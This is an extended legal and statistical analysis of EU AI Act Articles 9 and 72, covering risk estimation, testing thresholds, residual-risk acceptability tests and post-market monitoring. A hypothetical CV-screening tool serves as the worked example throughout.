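Article 9(3) excludes few of the risks that are hardest to deal with, because information counts as a way of reducing risk. A provider can almost always warn deployers about a weakness, and it can narrow the intended purpose so that they do not use the tool where it fails. Under a literal reading that overlooked this, a provider might claim that it did not have to consider the risk of discrimination against a certain group if no known technique could prevent it, which would reward providers for using the worst technology.

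Providers can only partly reduce some risks through design. If most employers in a region bought the same CV-screening tool, an applicant it underrated would face rejection almost everywhere. The provider can reduce the tool's errors, but it can do little about how many employers buy it. Lawmakers or competition authorities are better placed to deal with that part of the risk.

### Minors and vulnerable groups

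Under Article 9(9), the provider must consider whether the system is likely to harm people under 18 and, as appropriate, other vulnerable groups. This is relevant to the CV tool even though most applicants are adults, because 16-year-olds apply for apprenticeships, and a tool that learned from the careers of adults may give them low scores for their lack of experience.

*AI Risk Management* defines a vulnerable group as people who are more exposed to risk because of their socio-economic circumstances or a protected characteristic, such as disability or ethnic origin. People under 18 always count as vulnerable. Others may count because they depend on the system's decisions for their livelihood or have no practical way to contest a decision. The circumstances can be temporary and include job loss, illness and migration.

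For a CV tool, this definition covers a very large number of people, because many applicants are out of work and few can find out why an employer rejected them. The provider would do better to examine separately how the tool could harm disabled applicants, refugees, school leavers and other particular groups than to write that most applicants are vulnerable.

The provider can ask for help with this from representatives of people whom the system is likely to affect, such as charities, independent experts and ombudspersons. The draft calls these representatives "proxies". The provider could probably have learned about career breaks from a disability organisation before training the tool.

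Article 9(9) requires providers only to consider the effect on children and disabled people, and does not set a stricter limit on risk for them. But a provider cannot seriously consider the effect on a group if it looks only at the average for all applicants. It needs separate estimates, which are much harder to obtain when the group is small.

### Estimating the risk

The provider estimates a risk from its severity and probability. The draft does not require a number for severity. Under the draft, the estimate of probability should also take into account how likely people are to end up in the hazardous situation and whether someone can avoid or limit the harm.

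Suppose the tool makes a severe error for 1 applicant in 1,000. A severe error here means that it places a clearly qualified person in the bottom tenth of the ranking for a reason unrelated to the job. With 200,000 applications a year, this affects 200 people. If recruiters overlook 90% of these errors and the employer later corrects 5% of the remaining cases after a complaint, the expected number of people who lose a fair chance is:

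200,000 × 0.001 × 0.9 × 0.95 = 171 a year

If the provider instead assumes that recruiters overlook only 10% of the errors, the result is 19. This one assumption about human behaviour changes the estimate ninefold, although the software is the same. A provider whose estimate relies on human oversight should test that oversight too, for instance by planting known errors in a ranking and counting how many the recruiters notice.

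The provider needs to estimate the risks of misuse separately. It may not know how many employers will use the tool to choose staff for redundancy, but it can estimate how badly the tool would perform if they did. A tool trained to recognise promising applicants lacks data on how well current staff do their jobs, so its error rate could be many times higher than when assessing applicants. The provider might then conclude that a warning in the instructions is not enough and remove the option to upload lists of current staff.

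### Measures that affect each other

Article 9(5) sets an order for the measures, starting with design changes. Testing helps the provider choose among them. Suppose the provider takes 500 CVs from qualified applicants and makes a copy of each that differs only by a three-year career break. In 40 of the 500 pairs, the tool ranks the version with the break much lower. The provider now knows that the hazard is real and affects 8% of such CVs.

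The provider could remedy the problem by removing all employment dates before the tool reads the CVs, but the rankings would get worse for everybody because the tool could no longer distinguish ten years of experience from one. Article 9(4) requires the provider to consider such interactions between the Act's requirements and to strike an appropriate balance. A better measure may be to give the tool the total length of an applicant's experience without the dates of each job.

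Other requirements can conflict in the same way. Detailed logs make errors easier to trace, but they also store more data about applicants. Explaining each ranking helps recruiters oversee the tool but may also help applicants trick it. The provider therefore has to estimate the risks again after each change. It also needs CVs it has not used before for the new test, because developers could otherwise adjust the tool until it handled only those 500 pairs correctly.

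### What 3,000 test cases can prove

After the change, the provider tests the tool on 3,000 CVs drawn at random from the kind of applications it expects and finds no severe errors. The cautious estimate of the rate of severe errors is still its upper bound, not zero.

If the true probability of a severe error is p, and the test cases are independent, the probability of finding no error in n cases is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean test would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

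(1 − p)^n = 0.05

For small values of p, this gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. With 3,000 test cases, the upper bound is 3/3,000, or 0.1%. For 200,000 applications a year, that means up to 200 severe errors.

The true rate may be much lower, but the test cannot rule out one as high as 0.1%. The earlier assumption of 1 severe error in 1,000 applicants is therefore the cautious estimate that this test supports.

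The uncertainty is greater for small groups. Suppose 150 of the 3,000 test CVs come from disabled applicants and the system makes no severe errors on them. The upper bound on the severe error rate for this group is then 3/150, or 2%. If disabled people also make up 5% of the real applicants, 10,000 of them apply each year, and the bound allows up to 200 severe errors among them. This is the same number that the full test allows for all applicants, so all of those errors could affect disabled applicants, whose risk would then be twenty times the average.

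| Test cases without a severe error | 95% upper bound | Errors it allows in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 from all applicants | 0.1% | 200 among 200,000 |
| 150 from disabled applicants | 2% | 200 among 10,000 |
| 3,000 from disabled applicants | 0.1% | 10 among 10,000 |
| 60,000 from all applicants | 0.005% | 10 among 200,000 |

To get the bound for disabled applicants down to 0.1%, the provider needs 3,000 test cases from that group. With random sampling, it would have to test about 60,000 CVs to find that many. Deliberately seeking out CVs from disabled people takes less testing, but the provider then has to report the groups separately or weight the results, because the sample no longer resembles the real applicants.

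Further subdivision soon leaves too few people for a precise estimate. If only 15 of the 150 disabled applicants are over 55, finding no errors among them is still consistent with an error rate of up to about 18%. (The rule of three would give 20%, but the exact formula is better with so few cases.) Constructed pairs of CVs are more useful here because they can reveal that the tool treats older disabled applicants differently, though not how often this will happen in practice.

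The calculation also depends on conditions that the provider should check. Three thousand CVs from one council's search for accountants provide little evidence about applicants for cleaning jobs. If many of the CVs are nearly identical, the sample contains less information than 3,000 independent CVs would. And if the testers notice only half of the severe errors, the upper bound doubles to 0.2%, or 400 errors a year.

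Testing before release cannot rule out very rare errors at a reasonable cost. To lower the upper bound to one severe error a year, the provider would need 600,000 test cases without a failure, three times as many as the tool will process in a year.

### Thresholds set in advance

Article 9(8) requires the provider to test against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the intended purpose. A metric is what the provider measures, such as the share of severe errors, and a threshold is the value the system must meet to pass. The provider may test at any time during development, but must test before placing the system on the market or putting it into service.

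The word "prior" prevents a provider from choosing the pass mark after seeing the results. It should also require the provider to fix the number of tests in advance. If the true error rate is 0.1%, a test with 3,000 CVs has a 5% chance of finding no error. A provider that runs ten such tests has a 40% chance of getting at least one clean result, and could report only that one. An authority should therefore ask for the results of every test.

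The Act does not specify whether the threshold applies to the observed error rate or to its upper bound. Suppose the provider decides beforehand that severe errors must stay below 0.05%. The provider finds none in the test with 3,000 CVs, so the tool passes on the observed rate of 0% but fails on the upper bound of 0.1%. The provider would need 6,000 CVs without a severe error to pass on the upper bound. The upper bound is the better choice for severe harm, because a provider using the observed rate could pass by testing ten CVs and finding no severe errors.

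The choice of metric matters just as much, because an average accuracy of 99% can hide a group for which the tool performs badly. The provider of the CV tool could set one threshold for severe errors among all applicants, another for disabled applicants, and a third for the difference between versions of a CV with and without a career break. It could accept a wider margin for small changes in ranking, since a recruiter who interviews ten people will care little whether an applicant ranked third or fourth.

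Article 9(6) also requires tests to ensure that the system performs consistently. AI systems often perform worse when real data differ from the training data. If the provider trained its tool on CVs from large cities, it should include CVs from rural applicants in the test. It should also test again if the format of CVs changes noticeably before release.

### Testing in real-world conditions

Article 9(7) allows the provider to include tests in real-world conditions, subject to Article 60. The draft defines these as temporary tests of a system for its intended purpose, in the place where people will use it or another real setting, not in a laboratory or simulation. They can examine a system's usability as well as its performance.

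For the CV tool, a council could let its recruiters decide as usual while the tool ranks the same applications in the background. Applicants would run little risk of wrongful rejection because nobody would act on the ranking. If the provider found no severe error in 10,000 applications, the upper bound would fall to 0.03%, or 60 errors a year. But people would have to check the rankings, which would take more than 800 hours at five minutes per CV.

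Such a test cannot show whether recruiters trust the tool too much, because they never see its output. To find out, the provider would have to show them the rankings, and an applicant might then miss out on a job because of the experiment. The provider could limit this risk by having a second recruiter, who has not seen the ranking, review every rejection.

*AI Risk Management* notes that real-world tests can require the informed consent of the people who take part. Participants must first learn about everything relevant to their decision, including the hazards and risks. A job applicant may find it hard to refuse if they fear the employer will hold it against them. Consent therefore means little unless the council offers an equally good way to apply without taking part in the test.

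### The risk management file and who checks it

The provider keeps its results in a risk management file, which the draft defines as the records and other documents that risk management produces. The file includes a written test plan, which sets out the tests' objectives and how and when the provider will meet them. A test report may contain statistical analysis. For the CV tool, a reader should be able to trace the problem of career breaks from the hazard, through the first estimate and the design change, to the final test with its upper bounds.

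Providers that already have internal risk procedures under other EU laws can combine them with those of Article 9. A manufacturer of medical devices, for example, could add risks to fundamental rights to its existing risk file instead of starting a second one. But it must make sure that a method designed to rate injuries does not give every effect on rights the lowest rating.

*An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance* (2025) explains that the conformity assessment before sale also covers the duties in Article 9. The provider of a CV tool carries out this assessment itself under Annex VI of the Act. It verifies that its quality management system complies with Article 17 and examines the technical documentation, which must describe the risk management system. It also verifies that its design process and monitoring plans for the tool match that documentation. If the provider later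 modifies the tool substantially, it must repeat the assessment.

A provider of a biometric system may assess its own compliance only if it has applied harmonised standards or common specifications that cover the requirements. Otherwise, a notified body examines the quality management system and the technical documentation. The notified body can ask for the training and test data, and it carries out its own tests if it is not satisfied with the provider's.

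An outside examiner would probably ask why the provider of the CV tool tested only 150 disabled applicants. In a self-assessment, the provider has to ask this itself, knowing that more tests would cost money and might delay the release. It may hire an independent laboratory to make the result more credible, but it remains responsible for the outcome. A smaller precaution is to give the final check to employees who did not develop the tool and whose bonuses do not depend on the release date.

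### How providers assess risks today

The best evidence about current practice comes from *Assessing High-risk Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA). It draws on interviews with providers, deployers and experts between summer 2024 and early 2025, covering asylum, education, employment, law enforcement and public benefits. FRA held 38 interviews in Germany, Ireland, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden, according to Agence Europe's *European Union Agency for Fundamental Rights calls for better assessment of impact*.

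None of the providers or deployers in the study assessed risks to fundamental rights in a structured way. They focused mostly on data protection, technical aspects, and legal or business risks, and some also investigated bias. In its press release on the study, FRA (2025) reports that providers generally know about the risks to privacy and non-discrimination but that many overlook other rights. For example, providers of tools that assess children's reading often do not examine effects on the right to education.

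A provider working this way might well discover that its CV tool treats disabled applicants worse than others. It would be less likely to ask whether rejected applicants can find out what happened and challenge the decision, a question that concerns their right to an effective remedy.

From its interviews, FRA also found that the measures providers take were fragmented and their effectiveness unproven. Riehle, who summarises the study for the criminal law journal eucrim, notes that many rely heavily on human oversight, which may fail if people trust the system too much or do not notice its errors. In the CV tool example, changing the assumption about human oversight raised the estimate from 19 people a year to 171.

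The study included too few interviews to establish how common these weaknesses are across Europe, especially as some interviewees were experts rather than providers. The high-risk duties did not yet apply, and many interviewees were waiting for guidance. Several expected the Act to help them assess risks better and build better systems. CEN and CENELEC sent out their draft for comment more than a year after the last interviews, so the study cannot show whether providers would do better with a detailed method to follow.

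## Deciding when the remaining risk is acceptable

After changing the design and testing it, the provider of the CV-ranking tool still estimates that 171 people a year could lose a fair chance of a job because of a severe error. It now has to decide whether that risk is low enough to sell the tool. Article 9(5) requires that, with the provider's measures in place, the residual risk from each hazard and the overall residual risk of the system are "judged to be acceptable". The article sets no threshold and does not specify who makes the judgement. In practice the provider judges first, because it runs the risk management system and, for most Annex III systems, assesses its own compliance.

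Gasiola and colleagues explain that lawmakers themselves decided whether the risk was acceptable for prohibited and minimal-risk systems. The Act requires providers of high-risk systems to reduce risk to an acceptable level, but does not define that level.

*On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) turns the Act's requirements into questions for providers of recruitment tools based on large language models. A provider has to explain how it defines acceptable residual risk, and why the risk from each hazard and the overall risk are acceptable. It should set the definition before it sees the results, as it should with its test thresholds.

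### Each hazard and the whole system

The provider needs a limit for each hazard and another for the system as a whole. Suppose it accepts up to 30 wrongful rejections a year from each hazard, and the 171 cases come from six hazards that cause 28 or 29 each. Every hazard is within its limit, but together they still deny 171 people a fair chance. The provider should also check whether several hazards affect the same people, such as refugees with a foreign degree and a gap in employment.

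For each hazard, Article 9(5) requires only the "relevant" residual risk to be acceptable. This probably allows a provider to ignore trivial risks, such as the tool swapping the third and fourth candidates. But the provider can't ignore many small risks that add up to a large one, because the overall residual risk must also be acceptable.

### Design first, then controls and information

According to the European Commission's text of Article 9(5), a provider choosing its measures must ensure three things:

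- It eliminates or reduces the risks "in as far as technically feasible" through adequate design and development.
- Where appropriate, it adds mitigation and control measures for risks that it cannot eliminate.
- It gives deployers the information required by Article 13 and, where appropriate, training.

One design measure for the CV tool would be to give the model the total length of an applicant's experience without the dates of each job. As a control, the software could require recruiters to open some of the low-ranked CVs before they close a vacancy. The instructions could then warn that the provider tested the tool on only 150 disabled applicants, and a training course could teach recruiters not to rely too much on the ranking.

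The order matters because a warning is usually the cheapest measure for the provider and the least reliable for applicants. It works only if recruiters read it and act on it. The provider must also consider the knowledge, experience and training it can expect deployers to have, and where they will probably use the system. For example, a small council without a statistician may not understand a warning about confidence intervals.

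The words "technically feasible" apply only to design and development. Taken literally, they cover any change engineers can make, however much it costs, though the word "adequate" makes the requirement slightly less strict. But even a provider that has done everything feasible may not be allowed to sell its system, because the remaining risk must still be acceptable.

### How the wording changed

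The Commission proposed stricter rules in 2021. Parliament proposed a more flexible text on 14 June 2023, and both versions are available on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database. The final Act combines parts of each.

| Subject | Commission, 2021 | Parliament, 2023 | Final Act, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual risk from each hazard | "Any" | "Relevant" | "Relevant" |
| Standard of judgement | "Judged acceptable" | "Reasonably judged to be acceptable" | "Judged to be acceptable" |
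| Reduction through design | "As far as possible" | "As far as technically feasible" | "In as far as technically feasible" |
| Experts and external stakeholders | Not mentioned | Provider involves them when relevant | Only in Recital 65 |
| Weighing measures against the system's benefits | Not mentioned | Part of testing | Not mentioned |
| What the customer learns | The residual risks | The residual risks and the reasons for accepting them | The information required by Article 13 |

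Recital 65 states that the provider should document and explain its choice of measures and, when relevant, involve experts and external stakeholders. Recitals help courts interpret a law but don't create duties. So a provider doesn't breach Article 9(5) merely by failing to consult a disability organisation, though it may find its judgement harder to defend.

Parliament's text would also have required the provider to tell the council that buys the CV tool why 171 wrongful rejections a year were acceptable. The negotiators dropped this requirement. Under the final Act, the instructions must cover known and foreseeable circumstances that may lead to risks, but Article 9(5) does not require the provider to share its reasons for accepting those risks.

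### The case against "as far as possible"

During the negotiations, *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act* (Fraser and Bello y Villarino, 2023) argued that the Commission's version was unworkable. A provider can always take one more measure against a risk, so "as far as possible" sets no stopping point.

The phrase came from EU law on medical devices, where it had already caused trouble. In 2010 the Commission objected to the risk management standard for these devices because it let manufacturers take costs into account. ISO, the international standards organisation, then clarified with the Commission that manufacturers in Europe had to reduce all risks "without there being room for economic considerations". The association of the notified bodies that certify devices reported that it was now unclear when manufacturers could stop reducing risks. Some consultants advised their clients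 to keep the economic analysis in a separate document.

The EU later defined "as far as possible" for medical devices to mean as far as possible without worsening the balance of benefits and risks. Because the Commission left this definition out of its AI proposal, Fraser and Bello y Villarino inferred that it wanted the strict meaning. They feared that AI providers would also pretend to ignore costs while weighing them in private.

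This evidence is partly anecdotal, and an industry association has an interest in opposing strict rules. But the main objection doesn't depend on this evidence. Taken literally, "as far as possible" would require the provider of the CV tool to keep paying for ever smaller improvements, or to show applications in random order, which would remove the tool's bias but also make it useless.

Fraser and Bello y Villarino preferred Parliament's text because it relied on reasonableness, a concept that courts use in negligence cases. In common law countries, judges consider how likely and how severe the harm is, what a precaution costs, and how much the precaution makes the activity less useful. They rarely calculate the result, and instead look for an obvious disproportion between the risk and the effort to reduce it.

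Reducing a risk can also make a product less useful. An electrosurgical unit, which cuts tissue with electric current, would be less dangerous at low power, but below a certain level it would not cut. If a system brings little benefit, the remaining risk may be unreasonable even after the provider has taken the best possible precautions.

Fraser and Bello y Villarino acknowledge strong objections to their proposal. People disagree about how much each factor should count, and a company has an interest in resolving every doubt in favour of lower costs. The phrase "as far as possible" at least signals that the regulator will not tolerate recklessness. Fraser and Bello y Villarino would therefore give more weight to reducing risk than to saving money, and involve regulators and affected groups in the judgement.

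### Five tests for the same CV tool

The choice of test can change the result considerably. Suppose the provider could still add three design measures, one after the other, to reduce the 171 wrongful rejections.

| Further measure | Cost per year | People spared per year | Cost per person spared |
|---|---|---|---|
| More training data on unusual careers | €50,000 | 100 | €500 |
| A second model that flags doubtful rankings | €120,000 | 40 | €3,000 |
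| A separate model for each occupation | €900,000 | 20 | €45,000 |

Suppose also that the provider values each lost chance at €2,000, that its competitors have only improved their training data, and that recruiters working without any tool would wrongly overlook 250 people a year.

| Test | Measures required | Wrongful rejections left |
|---|---|---|
| As far as possible | All three | 11 |
| As low as reasonably practicable | Training data and second model | 31 |
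| Cost-benefit analysis | Training data | 71 |
| State of the art | Training data | 71 |
| Comparison with human decisions | None | 171 |

*Cost-benefit analysis.* The provider takes each further measure that costs less than the harm it prevents. If the harm is valued at €2,000 per person, the provider must buy the training data, which cost €500 per person, but not the second model, which costs €3,000. The €2,000 is the weak point, because a different value could change which measures are required. At €400, the amount the General Court awarded in *Bindl*, the provider would need neither measure, and at €4,000 it would need both. The calculation also treats a euro saved by the provider as equal to a euro's worth of harm to an applicant, who gains nothing from the saving.

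The *as low as reasonably practicable* (ALARP) test comes from safety regulation. It excuses a company only from measures whose burden is grossly disproportionate to the risk. If "grossly" means more than three times the value of the harm, the limit here is €6,000 per person, so the provider must add the second model but not the third measure. Fraser and Bello y Villarino note that some risk managers accept a larger disproportion for greater risks. They consider this suitable for AI, which can cause rare but very grave harm.

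An authority applying either test should look at each measure separately. Together, the three measures cost €1,070,000 and spare 160 people, or almost €6,700 per person. A provider that presented them as a single package could claim that it exceeded the ALARP limit, and so avoid paying for the training data, which cost only €500 per person spared.

A state-of-the-art test requires the provider to follow generally accepted good practice. An authority can check this fairly easily, and the requirement becomes stricter as technology improves. *Risk, reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* predicts that a bias which is tolerable today will stop being tolerable once developers have an established way to remove it. However, the test depends on the industry's own standards. Fraser and Bello y Villarino point out that Google announced that, to keep up with OpenAI, it would "recalibrate"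 the level of AI risk it accepted. If the leading companies all did this, the standard of good practice could fall even though the danger to the public had not changed.

*Comparison with human decisions.* Comparing a tool's errors with those of the recruiters it replaces is useful as a minimum requirement, because it would be odd to reject a tool that makes fewer errors than they do. However, the comparison gives a provider no reason to improve a tool that is already slightly better than people. The errors can also differ in more than number. Recruiters have different prejudices, so an applicant whom one of them overlooks may succeed with the next, whereas the tool repeats its error for every employer that buys it. The 171 people could also be mostly disabled, while the 250 were spread across all applicants.

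None of these tests can permit something that another law forbids. If the tool's remaining errors amount to unlawful discrimination against disabled applicants, they stay unlawful however much it would cost to correct them.

### Which test the final wording supports

Lawmakers removed "as far as possible" from Article 9 but kept it in Article 15, where it applies to the risk that a system which continues to learn will reinforce its own biased outputs. This suggests that they meant Article 9 to be less strict. Other parts of Article 9 support that view. The measures must be "appropriate and targeted" and achieve "an appropriate balance" between the Act's requirements, and the article covers only risks that the provider can "reasonably" reduce. The Act also aims to support innovation, which would suffer if providers had to pay for every conceivable measure.

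One could conclude from this that Article 9(5) allows an ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which the provider would carry out in two steps. It would first take every measure that prevents more harm than the measure's expense and any loss of usefulness combined. It would then weigh the remaining risk against the system's benefit to society. A tool that helps doctors recognise strokes could pass with a somewhat higher risk than one that decides who gets a bonus.

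The second step is hard to reconcile with the Act's drafting history. Parliament proposed weighing the measures against the system's benefits, but the final Act does not include this. Article 9 also does not expressly mention the balance of benefits and risks, as the rules on medical devices do. Ebers concludes that the Act leaves no room for weighing risks against benefits in this way. The first step is easier to defend, but it gives costs the same weight as harm, while the words "as far as technically feasible" suggest that reducing risk should come first.

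ALARP fits the wording best. It takes costs into account but requires the provider to spend more than a simple cost-benefit comparison would justify. *Risk, reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* also interprets the article this way. It compares the Act with the three zones safety engineers use. Intolerable risks correspond to the prohibited practices. Risks that are tolerable only after a company has reduced them as far as reasonably practicable correspond to high-risk systems. Broadly acceptable risks need little or no regulation.

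Only the Court of Justice can settle the question. Until it does, a provider that relies on a plain cost-benefit analysis takes a legal risk. Applying ALARP and recording the costs in the risk management file would be safer. An authority could then dispute the €2,000 or the factor of three, which it could not do if the provider kept its calculation in a separate document.

The record also matters because authorities and courts may examine the judgement only after something has gone wrong. People who know that an accident happened tend to overestimate how likely it was beforehand (hindsight bias). A fair reviewer would ask whether the provider used the information it had at the time and followed a sound procedure, much as some courts review company directors' business decisions. The reviewer should also assess the decision itself, because otherwise a provider could protect a bad decision by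 documenting it well.

### Acceptability criteria in the draft standard

The draft standard prEN 18228, *AI Risk Management*, requires providers to "establish objective criteria for risk acceptability" but does not specify acceptable levels. For the CV tool, an objective criterion might be that severe errors affect no more than 1 in 5,000 applicants overall and no more than 1 in 5,000 disabled applicants. "The risk must be reasonable" would not be objective, since two people could apply it to the same test results and disagree.

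The draft makes management responsible for the policy behind the criteria. This is sensible, because an engineer who has to meet a release date should not also set the criteria for acceptable risk. The draft has separate processes for setting and updating the criteria for individual residual risks and for the overall residual risk, so a provider cannot declare the system acceptable just because the risk from each hazard meets its criteria.

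The criteria must suit both the intended purpose and reasonably foreseeable misuse. The 2021 proposal's sentence on acceptability mentioned both, but the corresponding sentence in the final Article 9(5) mentions neither. Without the draft's addition, a provider might judge only the risk of using the CV tool for recruitment and ignore employers who use it to choose which staff to make redundant.

The provider must also take the state of the art into account when deciding whether a system is suitable for the market. The draft defines the state of the art as a developed stage of technical capability, based on consolidated findings of science, technology and experience. It includes generally accepted good practice but not necessarily the latest research. A new bias-removal method that exists only in a laboratory would therefore not yet count.

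Two annexes deal with the hardest parts of the task. One covers fundamental rights, including how their protection varies and how to set acceptability criteria for interferences with them. The other covers the objective evidence for the criteria. Both are informative, which means they offer guidance but no requirements. A provider could follow the standard without using either, as long as it set objective criteria another way.

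A limit can be objective in this sense without being correct. A limit of 1 wrongful rejection in 100 applicants would be just as easy to measure as 1 in 5,000, but it would allow 2,000 wrongful rejections a year. For the same reason, the standard would give providers only limited protection once the Commission listed it in the Official Journal. An authority could presume that a provider had set its criteria properly but still have reason to ask whether the limit itself was too generous.

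### Who should decide

An engineer can count wrongful rejections, but no test result can show that 31 are acceptable and 71 are not. Fraser and Bello y Villarino quote the Commission, which once called judging the acceptable level of risk for society "an eminently political responsibility".

EU product law is supposed to leave political decisions to lawmakers and only technical ones to standards organisations. *Inclusive AI governance* (Galvagna, 2023), a paper for the Ada Lovelace Institute, gives the example of the EU's rules for boats, where lawmakers set the maximum noise in decibels and engineers only work out how to meet it. The AI Act instead uses words like "appropriate" and "acceptable". The paper argues that this effectively delegates political decisions to private standards bodies, or to individual companies where the standards leave those decisions open.

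Most of the experts who draft the AI standards work for companies. Galvagna interviewed some of them, along with civil society organisations such as consumer and human rights groups. Most experts said these organisations face serious barriers to taking part, including the time it takes, the complexity of the process and the dominance of industry. Galvagna acknowledges that the sample was small, partly because the names of the committee's experts are generally not public. The Weizenbaum Institute, a German research institute, also warns that relying too much on private governance limits democratic oversight and weakens the protection of fundamental rights.

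Even choices that look technical can involve values. *Value-Laden Areas for Standardisation in the AI Act* distinguishes harms that affect what people get, such as a job or a loan, from the harm of being stereotyped. If a standard required providers of CV-screening tools to count only lost job opportunities, a tool that described every woman with children as "less flexible" could pass if it still recommended them for interview.

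Involving standards organisations also has advantages. Their experts know what developers can measure and achieve, which members of parliament usually do not. They can also revise a standard faster than the EU can amend a law, and the EU divided the work this way because legislation was too slow for technical detail. The Carnegie Endowment (2024), a US think tank, stresses that precise standards are hard to write for a technology as new as AI, especially for discrimination and other non-physical harms. Lawmakers would face the same difficulty if they put the details into the Act.

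The standards organisations also face limits. The Commission can refuse to list a standard and adopt common specifications instead. Its request for the AI standards called for expertise in fundamental rights and the involvement of civil society. Public access has also improved. On 5 March 2024, in a case that Gornet and Maxwell discuss, the Court of Justice found an overriding public interest in disclosing harmonised standards. But the Commission can correct the organisations' work only if its officials are willing to make the value judgements that lawmakers avoided.

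The draft standard sets no levels of acceptable risk, so a private committee would not decide how many wrongful rejections Europe should tolerate. That addresses part of the criticism, but the decision then passes to the provider, which has an even weaker claim to make it. The committee must at least consult outside groups and seek agreement among its members, while the provider can choose alone and profits from a limit that allows more risk.

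*Three pathways for standardisation* (Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt, 2024) proposes that standards require "ethical disclosure by default", with minimum rules for testing, documentation and public reporting. The provider would supply the facts, and people with the legitimacy to decide would make the difficult choices locally. For the CV tool, the provider would publish the error rates for different groups, and the council could hear from disabled residents before deciding whether to use the tool.

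This would fill much of the gap left when lawmakers dropped the duty to share the reasons for accepting a risk. It would also reflect the distinction between social acceptance and ethical acceptability, which *Acceptable Misalignment* (2026) considers crucial. Applicants may put up with a tool because they need the job or don't know the tool exists, but that does not make the risk acceptable. Conversely, an applicant may have good reason to distrust a tool whose risk the provider has judged acceptable, even though the Act, as *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act* argues, equates trustworthiness with acceptable risk.

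Disclosure works less well when the deployer has the same interests as the provider. A council answers to voters, but a private retailer may want a cheap tool and not care about the people it rejects. For common uses such as recruitment, the Commission should therefore set a limit, for example on how much the rate of severe errors may differ between groups. Standards organisations could specify how to measure it, and providers could choose stricter limits. The Commission's limit could only rule out the worst systems, because no single limit would suit every job and country, as Gornet and Maxwell's doubts about certifying fundamental rights suggest. Until such a limit exists, a council can ask the provider for its acceptability criteria, and the reasons for them, before signing the contract.

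## Revising risk estimates with data from use

Before release, the provider of the CV-ranking tool estimated that 171 people a year would lose a fair chance of a job. The estimate relied on 3,000 test CVs and a guess about how often recruiters overlook the tool's errors. Once employers use the tool, the provider can replace the guess with observations, which the Act requires it to actively collect.

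### The monitoring system and its plan

Article 72 requires the provider to set up and document a post-market monitoring system. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 72*, the Commission's online edition of the text, the provider must "actively and systematically" collect, document and analyse data on the AI system's performance throughout its lifetime. A provider that only waits for complaints does not comply. The data may come from deployers or other sources, and must allow the provider to judge whether the AI system still meets the requirements in Articles 8 to 15. The monitoring must be proportionate to the technology and its risks, so a tool that ranks 200,000 applicants a year needs more monitoring than one a sports club uses every summer.

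Where relevant, the provider must also analyse how its system interacts with other AI systems. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) describes a hospital where one system estimates each patient's risk before surgery and another uses that score to set alarm thresholds on the ward. If the provider of the first system recalibrates its model, the alarms may become less reliable even though nobody has changed the alarm system.

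The provider bases its monitoring on a plan, which is part of the technical documentation and so must exist before the system goes on sale. The original Act, as reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter IX*, required the Commission to adopt a binding template and a list of elements for the plan by 2 February 2026. The Omnibus replaced this with the guidance and voluntary template due by 2 September 2027. The European Parliament and Council argue that this lets providers tailor the monitoring to their own organisation. But the template may arrive only three months before the rules for Annex III systems apply, and two providers of CV tools may still measure different things. A short binding list of elements, such as the number of decisions audited, would have made their results easier to compare.

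Manufacturers of medical devices and other products in Section A of Annex I may add the AI elements to their existing monitoring plans, if the level of protection is equivalent. Financial institutions have the same option for AI systems used for purposes such as credit scoring.

The date when Article 72 starts to apply is not entirely clear. The Omnibus postponed only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, and Article 72 is in Chapter IX. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"* concludes that the monitoring duty has applied to Annex I products in Section A since 2 August 2026. However, the postponed sections contain both the rules that define a high-risk system and the requirements a provider would check it against, so the duty requires hardly anything until those sections apply.

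### Logs and the deployer's part

The provider does not see what happens in a council's recruitment office, so it depends on logs and on what the council reports. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to record events automatically. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping*, the logs must help identify risks and substantial modifications, support the provider's monitoring, and let the deployer monitor the system's operation.

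*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a 2026 conference paper, argues that typical logs record inputs, outputs and errors but miss failures in how people and AI work together, such as unclear roles or poor oversight. For the CV tool, the estimated harm depends heavily on how many of its errors recruiters notice. The provider cannot tell this from a log of the rankings alone, and would also need to know whether the recruiter opened a low-ranked CV and whether they overruled the tool.

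The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 26* requires deployers to monitor the system according to its instructions and, where relevant, inform the provider. If deployers have reason to believe that the system may present a risk even when used as instructed, they must suspend its use and inform the provider (or distributor) and the market surveillance authority without undue delay.

Deployers monitor the system according to the provider's instructions, so the provider largely determines what it will learn. If the provider uses the instructions to ask the council for a monthly report of how often recruiters overruled the ranking, it has a good chance of getting that figure. If it only asks the council to "report any problems", it will probably hear very little.

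Deployers must keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law sets a different period. If they keep logs for only six months, a yearly audit would find half the year's records deleted. The provider of the CV tool should therefore ask deployers to keep logs longer, as far as data protection law allows. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, observes that most mid-sized companies have retention policies but often cannot prove that these cover their AI systems or that anyone knows how to retrieve the logs.

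The monitoring duties of providers and deployers do not cover the sensitive operational data of law enforcement authorities. Providers may therefore learn least about errors in police systems, even though some of those errors could send someone to prison.

### An audit of 20,000 decisions

Suppose that after a year the provider draws 20,000 of the 200,000 decisions at random and has specialists reread the CVs. They count a severe failure if one of the tool's severe errors, which put a clearly qualified person in the bottom tenth, led to a rejection that nobody corrected. They find eight:

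8 / 20,000 = 0.04%

0.0004 × 200,000 = 80 people a year

Another random sample might have contained five such failures, or twelve. For a count of eight rare and independent events, the 95% interval runs from about 3.5 to 15.8. Since the audit covered a tenth of the decisions, this corresponds to between 35 and 158 people a year. The provider's earlier estimate of 171 is above this range, so it can lower the estimate to 80. But if its acceptability criterion allows 1 severe failure in 5,000 applicants, or 40 a year, the new estimate is still twice the limit. The interval includes 40, so the tool may meet the limit, but the provider has no good reason to assume that it does.

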